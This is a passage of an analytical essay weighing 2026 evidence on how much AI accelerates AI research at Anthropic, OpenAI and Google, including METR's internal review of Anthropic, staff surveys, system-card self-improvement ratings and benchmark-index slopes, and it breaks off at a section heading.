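Other differences could make the trials overstate how much AI speeds up AI research. METR tested only programming, on short tasks with a fairly clear goal, and left out design discussions and the review of other people's code. Nobody in the trials had to wait for scarce chips. Even a perfect measurement of task speedup inside an AI company would leave its research labour uplift and progress multiplier unknown.

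METR is considering other designs, including shorter trials with higher pay and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also bar some developers from using AI at all, instead of only on some of their tasks. Developers could then no longer hold back the tasks that suit AI best, but even more might refuse to take part. Trials also become more expensive as AI improves, because METR has to pay for all the hours people work without AI.

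For AI companies, METR recommends careful surveys that ask managers, rather than individual engineers, how much more valuable their employees' work has become. Managers decide how much to spend on AI, so their answers may be more realistic.

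## What do AI companies report about their own speedup?

Anthropic asks its researchers how much more they get done with AI, much as METR recommends. OpenAI asks its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI agents. Both companies also publish success rates and figures on code or agent use, while Google has reported little beyond the share of its code written by AI and some remarks by executives. Few of these figures directly measure task speedup, coding uplift, research labour uplift or the progress multiplier. In most cases the company chose the question, collected the answers and decided what to publish.

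### What Anthropic's staff believe

In a March 2026 poll, 130 people from Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June report, says the question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks. The answer is therefore an estimate of research labour uplift, although each person judged only their own output. The AI Futures Project uses a geometric mean of 4 from an April survey, which may be the same poll summarised differently.

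If the uplift were 4x and labour counted for half of progress, the progress multiplier would be 2. Anthropic expects that the true uplift was "somewhat lower" than 4x but doesn't say by how much.

Reported speedup rose from 1.25x in the earlier survey of heavy users to about 12x among users of the best internal model. If the real speedup had not grown, respondents' exaggeration would have had to grow almost tenfold. That seems unlikely, even though the surveys differed, so some of the rise is probably real.

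In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It supported this claim with a staff survey about using Claude Opus 4.6. In a review published in May, METR judged this evidence inadequate, saying that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier work had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

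METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had considered whether AI could automate research fully, but AI might accelerate research substantially well before that point, which could also be dangerous. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

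The March poll was probably large enough to avoid METR's first criticism, but the calibration problem remains. If such a survey is weak evidence that AI is far from automating research, it is also weak evidence that AI has quadrupled researchers' output.

### Code and tests at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A speedup can't be calculated from that share alone. The eightfold rise in code per engineer, which Kwa and Rush used to derive their estimates, is a closer measure of coding uplift, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

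For example, Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Four years of work in one month is a task speedup of 48, but Anthropic counts these fixes as work that would not otherwise have happened (Cadillac tasks). The speedup of 48 therefore overstates what the company gained.

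Anthropic repeats a more controlled test with every model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

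The 52 measures the speedup in how fast the code runs, not in how fast anyone completes the task. Calculating a task speedup would require knowing how long a person would take to reach 52, which Anthropic doesn't report. The result also doesn't imply that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times faster. The starting code in the test evidently left a lot of room for improvement, whereas engineers have already spent years on the code that trains the company's main models. The test is good evidence that AI has become much better at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

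### Choosing what to do next

The AI Futures Project expects research taste to matter most once coding is automated, and Anthropic has tried to test models for it. The company collected 129 moments from research sessions in early 2026 when a researcher took an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each model's answer with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

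Anthropic picked moments at which people had chosen badly, so Claude making better choices at those moments doesn't mean that it has better taste than Anthropic's researchers. The improvement between models is more informative than any one model's score, because every model faced the same 129 moments. But deciding what to try next in a stalled session is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme.

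Anthropic also had a team of Claude agents work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. They worked for 800 hours in total, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of parallel work than of speed. People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-size models.

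In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), an outside test with no fixed score, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a success rate, but they fit the same division of labour, in which AI can do the engineering while people remain better at judging what makes good research. If the agents had saved the authors weeks of coding, the coding uplift would have been large even though they produced no usable paper.

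### Anthropic's index and its test for a doubling

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI at least collaborated with the researchers on more than 90% of the tasks. Anthropic's own models made the ratings.

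Like the share of code, the index doesn't measure speedup, but people have extrapolated it to estimate when AI will take over the work. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed curve. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 100% around February 2028. If it instead follows an S-shaped curve, with the odds multiplying by the same factor every six months, it reaches about 92% by February 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027. Two observations are too few to distinguish between these curves, and none of the curves accounts for the possibility that the last few percent will be much harder.

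Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, come closest to reporting a progress multiplier. Anthropic uses them to assess whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September estimated a speedup of at least 1.5, and the card for a smaller model, Haiku, gave about 1.7. Even if AI caused all of the 1.7 speedup, it would be less than a doubling.

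These are estimates of pace, so they equal the progress multiplier only if nothing else changed. They also depend on which models the company includes. The estimate rose from 1.7 to the 1.9 in METR's report when the company added more internal models. The same blogger, thezvi, suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that part of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up with OpenAI, which it used to trail on the ECI and has now matched. A company that is behind can copy ideas and buy the computing power it lacks, so it could improve unusually fast for a while without any help from AI.

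### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the same post, OpenAI acknowledges that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

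These statements are compatible because "can" is a weak word. A system meets the definition even if it only sometimes completes a multi-day task and a researcher corrects it along the way. The claim therefore describes AI's capability, not any of the four kinds of speedup.

OpenAI wrote that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July, but Naam read its chart as flat. An update two months later, also called *Research acceleration*, showed a clearer rise. Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks.

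OpenAI's figures may still not measure the improvement correctly. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update, reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models got better. The figures understate AI's progress if staff now delegate harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if staff have learned which tasks suit the agents.

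Suppose researchers give an agent every task of two to four hours, spend a fifth of each task's usual time checking the result, and redo the failed tasks by hand. If the agent succeeds on 23% of tasks, the work takes 97% of the old time (0.77 + 0.2). If it succeeds on 46%, the work takes 74% of the old time, a speedup of 1.35, or 1.85 if checking took no time. The true speedup could be higher, since agents also help with tasks they can't finish alone and researchers can run several at once, or lower if mistakes are hard to find. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes work that looked finished but needed substantial correction.

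The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work.

| Task at OpenAI | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Coding may be easier to automate than choosing research directions, but some coding tasks are still hard for agents. They fail three times out of four at writing the software that serves OpenAI's own models. By Amdahl's law, the tasks agents do poorly limit the overall speedup, and OpenAI likewise expects the pace of progress to rise more slowly than its figures for agent activity.

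Those figures have risen very quickly. In August 2026, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in OpenAI's research organisation. By October, the median researcher was using about $2,400 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten used about $23,000 or more. These amounts show that the company values agents, but they measure an input to research rather than its results. They also exceed what OpenAI spends to run the models if its prices are higher than its costs. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than ever before, but the company had much more computing power to run them on.

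### What OpenAI's researchers would give up

The best evidence from OpenAI may be a survey that asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the latest coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Comparing the agents with something whose value they know may be easier for staff than imagining their output without AI.

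If a team of six with agents is worth as much as a team of ten without them, research labour uplift is 10/6, or about 1.7. If labour has an exponent of a and computing power an exponent of 1 - a, the two answers together also give a rough progress multiplier. Since keeping the agents makes up for either loss, their effect on progress is

(1/0.6)^a according to the first answer, and (1/0.7)^(1 - a) according to the second.

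The answers are consistent with each other if a is about 0.41, which gives a progress multiplier of 1.23. That exponent is close to the one half used in earlier examples, so the answers also fit a common view of how research works.

This calculation relies heavily on two survey medians and could be wrong in either direction. If a team would let its least productive members go first, losing 40% of its people would reduce its labour by less than 40%, and the true uplift is below 1.7. Teams have also reorganised their work around agents, so suddenly losing the agents would slow them more than never having had them. On the other hand, the question was about the latest agents, so respondents who assumed they could fall back on older ones left out the value of the work those older agents already do.

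Still, 1.7 is well below the 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in March, even though OpenAI asked months later, about newer models. The companies may really differ that much, but the wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap. METR also got lower answers when it asked people about value instead of speed.

OpenAI's researchers also gave people most of the credit for the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, its latest leading models. Those who work on safety or the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas. Some who work on pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed ideas with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had contributed important ideas of its own. Staff generally thought they still had better research taste than AI, though one doubted this would last long.

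### A rating of High

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, Astra and Sol. As thezvi quotes it, OpenAI rates Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, making it the company's first publicly released model with that rating. Sol does not reach "High", which is one level below "Critical" on OpenAI's scale.

The company used five tests. A model had to:

- find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed
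- write fast code for one of OpenAI's own chips
- train a small language model to a set accuracy in less time
- improve a trained model on a given task, with limited time and computing power
- build models for machine-learning competitions

Four of these tasks have a clear score, and the first has a cause to find. None requires the model to decide what is worth researching. On the small language model, Astra cut training time by 42.87% on average and Sol by 14.59%, according to therandomarchivist. The code therefore ran 1.75 times as fast with Astra's changes and 1.17 times as fast with Sol's. Like Anthropic's figure of 52, these figures measure how fast code runs, but they can't be compared with the 52 because the companies started from different code.

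A High rating is therefore evidence of ability, but it can't be converted into a speedup. Mowshowitz doubts that the tests alone give a full picture, but thinks they are good enough when combined with experience using the model inside the company.

### Is OpenAI progressing faster?

OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the ECI. Epoch AI finds that the leading models across all companies have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The ratio of these rates is 1.17, far below the 1.9 at Anthropic. This is only a rough estimate of acceleration because it compares one company with the whole industry on slightly different indices. OpenAI also paused some training in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons, which may have slowed progress regardless of how much AI contributed. But if AI had doubled OpenAI's pace over the whole period,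 the gap would probably be larger.

A second measure, the log of perplexity, points towards faster progress. It captures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) that GPT-5.2 scored little better almost three years later, but that GPT-6.2 then scored far better. The measure covers only pretraining, so it misses most of the progress OpenAI made in between with reasoning models. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

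OpenAI, the company with the steeper curve, attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. Together with the survey and the index, this fits a progress multiplier at OpenAI closer to 1.2 than to 2. OpenAI hasn't published such an estimate, and each of the three pieces of evidence could be wrong for a different reason.

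### Google's remarks

Google has published much less. AI writes 50% of its code, but that does not establish a speedup. Therandomarchivist reports that co-founder Sergey Brin said in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Two weeks later, according to the same source, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already making Google's training and releases faster, and that he expected further acceleration over the next twelve months.

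Pichai came close to claiming a progress multiplier above 1, but he gave neither its size nor a method for measuring it. His claim would be true whether AI had made Google 5% faster or five times faster. Forecasters with short timelines and those with long timelines both expected at least a 5% speedup, so the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1.

### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to hide

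Anthropic and OpenAI both have a lot of money at stake. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), published days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors would pay more for a company whose product helps it build its next product. The employees who answer surveys may also own shares, and they have chosen to work on AI, presumably because they think it matters.

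The companies' political aims also give them a reason to report a large speedup, because their proposals sound more urgent if AI research is already speeding up a lot. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to talk to lawmakers about recursive self-improvement in the months after its June report. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's September figures came out alongside a call by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

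But companies also have reasons to report a low figure. A company that admits its AI is close to a danger threshold may have to add safeguards, delay a release or answer to regulators. When Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" in its February report, the mistake made its model look safer. METR does not suggest that this was deliberate, but a company is less likely to look for errors in a result that suits it.

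Competition gives companies a reason to withhold their best evidence. Pachocki acknowledged that rivals can tell from the perplexity figures where OpenAI stands, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. If companies keep their most useful numbers secret, the ones they publish will tend to reveal little, such as the share of code written by AI.

These pressures affect different documents, so they don't simply cancel out. A company is more likely to exaggerate in a report on how AI is changing it, and more likely to understate in a safety report that has to justify a release. A company's statement deserves more weight when it goes against the purpose of the document it appears in. Anthropic's warning about its own code count is one example. OpenAI's High rating is another, since it came in the card for a model the company wanted to release.

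Even honest self-reports may do little to separate short from long timelines. Suppose staff would have a 60% chance of reporting an uplift of 4 if the true figure were 3, and a 40% chance if it were 1.5. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely would, after hearing that report, give 3 only a 60% chance. The report would change their AGI forecast even less, because many people with long timelines also expect a high uplift.

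## What did METR find inside Anthropic in 2026?

In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey and recommended that the company also report other evidence, especially signs that would appear earlier. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic let a small METR team examine such evidence in its internal data. The team wanted to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI.

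METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can partly check the first claim because METR published a graph of the benchmark scores, but most of the evidence for the second is secret.

### What METR could see

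thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received. It included:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, with sample tasks
- past figures on the efficiency of algorithms, and on how well the company used its chips and data
- the computing power used for training, broken down by domain
- staff numbers, and which people contributed to which advances
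- counts of code, spending on AI agents and each team's estimates of its own uplift
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

The team also interviewed about 15 employees and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

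METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies have given it free use of their models. Its team does not seem to have set out to find a doubling. METR explains that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and much of progress depends on computing power, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast to produce one.

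### Two slopes

The main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's analysis gives the scores one slope up to October 2025 and another afterwards:

gain per year before October 2025 = b

gain per year afterwards = k × b

The estimate of k is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment with several new versions of METR's graph, puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which would make the earlier trend about 15 points a year. At these rates, Anthropic gained about as many points in the last year as in the previous two, which is how METR describes the result.

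METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence other than benchmarks, is less precise. Most of the team settled on a factor of about 2, but METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

### Why training compute does not explain the change

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the difference between the slopes before and after October 2025. Companies improve their models partly by training them with more computing power, but if training compute grew at the same rate in both periods, it added the same number of points to both slopes.

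Since additional training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the total did. Suppose half of the earlier 15 points a year came from additional training compute, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed for *AI 2027*. That half still contributes 7.5 points a year, so everything else, mainly better algorithms and data, must have gone from 7.5 points a year to 21.5, almost three times as fast.

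The same reasoning applies to other inputs. If a company's research staff doubled every year both before and after October 2025, hiring cannot have changed the trend, because only faster hiring could have. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor behind the speedup, and by dprkay's count two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it. Chips for experiments are another possible cause, because METR's confident statement covers only the growth of training compute. Anthropic has had the money for both. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, its revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with three- to fourfold at OpenAI.

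### From a doubling to a progress multiplier

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure.

METR's central estimates, that Anthropic's pace doubled and that AI supplied 80% of the doubling, imply a progress multiplier of about 1.7 to 1.8. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be 1.2, and the multiplier is 2/1.2, or 1.67. If the causes multiply each other instead, AI's share is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Adding 80% to the old pace gives 1.8.

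The next table uses the first of these calculations.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | AI explains 50% of the increase | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.14 | 3 |

All these multipliers are slightly too low if AI was already speeding up progress before October 2025. An average speedup of 5% in the baseline period would raise 1.67 to 1.74.

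With Greenblatt's weights for labour and computing, a multiplier of 1.7 requires AI to have made Anthropic's researchers about 2.6 times as productive, close to Kwa's guess of 2.5 for this uplift. However, that calculation lets AI speed up every source of progress. If half of the old pace came from training compute that kept growing at its usual rate, AI must have raised the remainder from 0.7 to 1.5 times the old total pace. That 2.1-fold increase would take an uplift of about 4. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in March, but Kwa's estimate, which used data from the second quarter, is well below that. So either uplift rose a lot by October, or METR's central estimate is somewhat high, or researchers' work contributes more to progress than this split assumes.

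### What the staff said

In an interview, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. These extra experiments resemble Cadillac tasks, because people had not thought them worth a day's effort. But research is partly a search for surprises, so quick experiments on unpromising ideas may be worth more than quick personal apps. METR was told that AI still contributes mainly as an assistant, with some signs that work it does alone will soon matter more.

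The 12-fold productivity gain comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. According to The Indian Express, that is twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If the true uplift to research labour were 12-fold, Greenblatt's weights would imply progress at 3.9 times the unaided pace, twice as fast as the benchmark scores show. METR considers the surveys and interviews together consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, but they would also be consistent with several other values.

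The timing of the acceleration is harder to explain. METR's second slope begins in October 2025, when AI was probably not helping much. Anthropic's heavy users reported an uplift of only 1.25 around that time, which would raise the pace of progress by about 13%. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and thinks AI's share has grown since. But if one straight line fits the whole year, the other causes must have faded at about the same rate as AI's help grew, which would be quite a coincidence.

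A simpler possibility is that the pace kept rising. An average speedup of 1.9 times over the year could mean 1.5 in the first half and 2.3 in the second. This is close to dprkay's hypothesis that Anthropic went about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and only recently became twice as fast. METR also lists recent increases in some growth rates as a reason it may be underestimating the acceleration. If the pace did keep rising, AI could explain most of today's speedup even though it explains little of the initial speedup.

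### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's system cards assess whether acceleration has reached a sustained doubling, the level the company watches for. In the public version of its August risk report, quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic described the speedup from AI as substantial but still short of a doubling.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate of just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on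 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments, she wrote that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

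Whether she is right depends on what has to double. If it is the pace of progress, an estimate of 1.9 or 2 is too close to the threshold to distinguish from it. If AI itself has to cause the doubling, METR's central estimates put Anthropic slightly short, at 1.7 to 1.8. The doubling must also be "sustained", so a single jump in scores would not qualify, however large. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends from well below the threshold to well above it. A safety policy that depends on the difference between 1.8 and 2 needs more precision than even an investigation with unusually deep access could provide, so Anthropic would do better to prepare for the threshold before it has proof.

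### How much the estimate depends on the data

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or from how the index converts test results into points. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) and Brinsa both report how much METR's estimate changes under different analyses, and dprkay tried other ways to fit the graph.

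| Analysis | Recent pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other companies included | 1.4 |
| A jump at Mythos and a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 |
| The same, with the new slope ten weeks later (dprkay) | 1.69 |

The difficulty of tasks matters because nobody can observe a model's ability directly. In a study of whether AI has accelerated, Epoch AI builds an index with a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that an AI solves a task is

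1 / (1 + e^(-a(θ - d)))

Here θ is the AI's ability, d is the difficulty of the task, and a is how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The researchers then rescale the abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. This rescaling multiplies both slopes by the same number, so it cannot create an acceleration, although stretching only the top of the scale can.

Suppose each year's new models used to solve 30 tasks that earlier ones could not, and these tasks were half a point apart in difficulty. The index would have risen 15 points a year. Suppose they now solve 40 such tasks a year. If the harder tasks are also half a point apart, the index rises 20 points a year and progress is 1.33 times as fast. If they are three quarters of a point apart, it rises 30 points and progress has doubled. Only the newest models can solve these tasks, so there is little data to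 show which spacing is right. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark scores alone cannot rule out a very small acceleration.

A second problem is that one unusually good model could have made the pace appear to change. Mythos Preview, from the spring of 2026, was far better than the Opus models around it. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could argue that scores jumped once with Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models count against this. According to The Indian Express, METR calls them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. If the pace had returned to 15 points a year after a jump, these later models' scores should have fallen further and further below a line that rises by 29 points a year.

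Scores that keep up with the steeper line are good evidence of a lasting change in slope, but they do not rule out a jump. When dprkay allowed for both a jump and a change in slope, the later slope was still 1.63 times the earlier one. If AI explains 80% of that change in slope, the progress multiplier is about 1.45. These estimates come from a short forum comment with plots that Claude made, so they deserve less trust than METR's analysis. They do show that a reader can accept all of METR's published data points and get a noticeably smaller multiplier.

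The three unreleased models may also add less information than three separate models would. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models, and dprkay infers that each shares an underlying model with its public counterpart. They score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than those counterparts, which equals about three weeks of progress at the recent pace.

The choice of models also affects the slope. Without any Mythos models, dprkay gets a recent trend of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 among the Mythos models. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may be training its smaller models on Mythos output, which would let them catch up quickly for a time.

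The factor of 1.9 also depends on the baseline. It could mean that Anthropic is fast now or that it was slow before, and METR acknowledges reasons to think the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If a more typical rate for Anthropic had been 19 points a year instead of 15, the same recent progress would be an acceleration of 1.5. Including other companies' models in the analysis lowers the acceleration to 1.4, which also suggests that Anthropic's baseline was low. If AI explained 80% of the 1.4 acceleration too, the multiplier would be 1.3.

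Finally, all these figures concern tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR said it could be overstating its findings, because the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Companies can train models on automatically graded tasks, so progress on them may be faster than on messier work. But METR also saw evidence that the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects. This uncertainty may matter more for forecasting AGI than the exact slope, since nearly all cognitive work includes a great deal that no program can grade.

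The estimate of 1.9 would be too high if the baseline was slow, if progress jumped at Mythos, or if it relies on easily graded tasks. It would be too low for October if the pace rose during the year. Some acceleration is still the best explanation of the data, and a range of 1.4 to 2 is easier to defend than any single figure.

### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR warns that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

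The redactions affect some conclusions more than others. The AECI graph is public, so anyone could replot it within days. The evidence on what caused the acceleration, which the progress multiplier depends on, is mostly hidden. One Anthropic researcher, whom METR calls L, told the team which explanation they favoured, but the published text gives it only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Readers cannot tell whether that factor is minor or could account for half of the speedup.

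METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. thezvi reads METR as implying that the full case is stronger than the public argument, which contains only what METR was allowed to say. But secrecy alone doesn't show that the hidden evidence is strong. Readers can conclude at most that people who saw everything still arrived at a wide range.

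Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full. He says that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also promises a report within weeks on the company's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

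His argument is a reasonable one against publication, but a weaker one against letting anyone else see the evidence. A second group of evaluators could read the full report under the same terms and say whether they agreed with METR. thezvi suggests that Congress should demand to see it.

### Bottlenecks in the next year

METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration and saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data over the next 12 months. If that is right, Anthropic has not yet hit the chip shortage that proponents of the bottleneck view expect to limit progress.

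The finding about bottlenecks is one of the report's least secure. METR's understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, and a multiplier below 2 is too low for a bottleneck to show clearly.

There may be limits beyond the four that METR names. At OpenAI, the cost of the AI that each researcher uses has been doubling so quickly that dprkay expects room for only a few more doublings. Shifting training compute towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward, can give only a one-time gain, and companies may have little left to shift if reinforcement learning already takes up most of that compute.

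### Why Epoch AI's index shows no acceleration

On Epoch AI's public index, the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024, with no clear change of pace in 2026. Anthropic's index rose by about 15 points a year, then by 29 points a year. If a point represents roughly the same improvement on both indexes, Anthropic used to improve at about the industry's rate and now improves about twice as fast.

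Both trends can be correct, because Epoch AI's trend tracks the best model from any company. A company that is behind can speed up a lot without changing that trend. Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, and Anthropic starts 10 points behind and gains 29. Anthropic catches up after almost nine months, and the public trend doesn't change until then. Anthropic trailed OpenAI on the ECI before matching it, so this probably explains part of the difference.

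Unreleased models explain some of the rest. METR dates each model by the day most Anthropic employees could use it, according to Brinsa, while Epoch AI can score only released models. A constant delay between internal access and release would make an acceleration show up later in public but would not hide it, since the whole curve would shift without changing its slope. If the delay grew, it would flatten the public curve for as long as it kept growing.

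The indices may also measure somewhat different things. If Anthropic's index contains more coding and long agent tasks than Epoch AI's, and models have improved faster at those than at the other subjects Epoch AI covers, only Anthropic's index would bend upwards. Here too, the slope depends on how far apart in difficulty an index places the hardest tasks, so two indices can produce different slopes from the same test results.

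These explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If Anthropic has really doubled its pace and is now level with the leader, Epoch AI's index should start to rise by well over 20 points a year once Anthropic releases its newer models. If much of the acceleration came from catching up, Anthropic's rate of improvement should fall back towards the industry's. If the AECI keeps rising at 29 points a year while Anthropic's released models gain only about 15 on the public index, the most likely explanation is the difference between the indices.

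## How far did the 2026 findings move forecasters, and how far should they have?

METR's report let forecasters compare a measured speedup with their earlier written predictions. The speedup surprised even those with short timelines. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, in line with METR's central estimates. Kokotajlo's August forecast was the most aggressive in the group, yet his version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November.

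### What forecasters had expected

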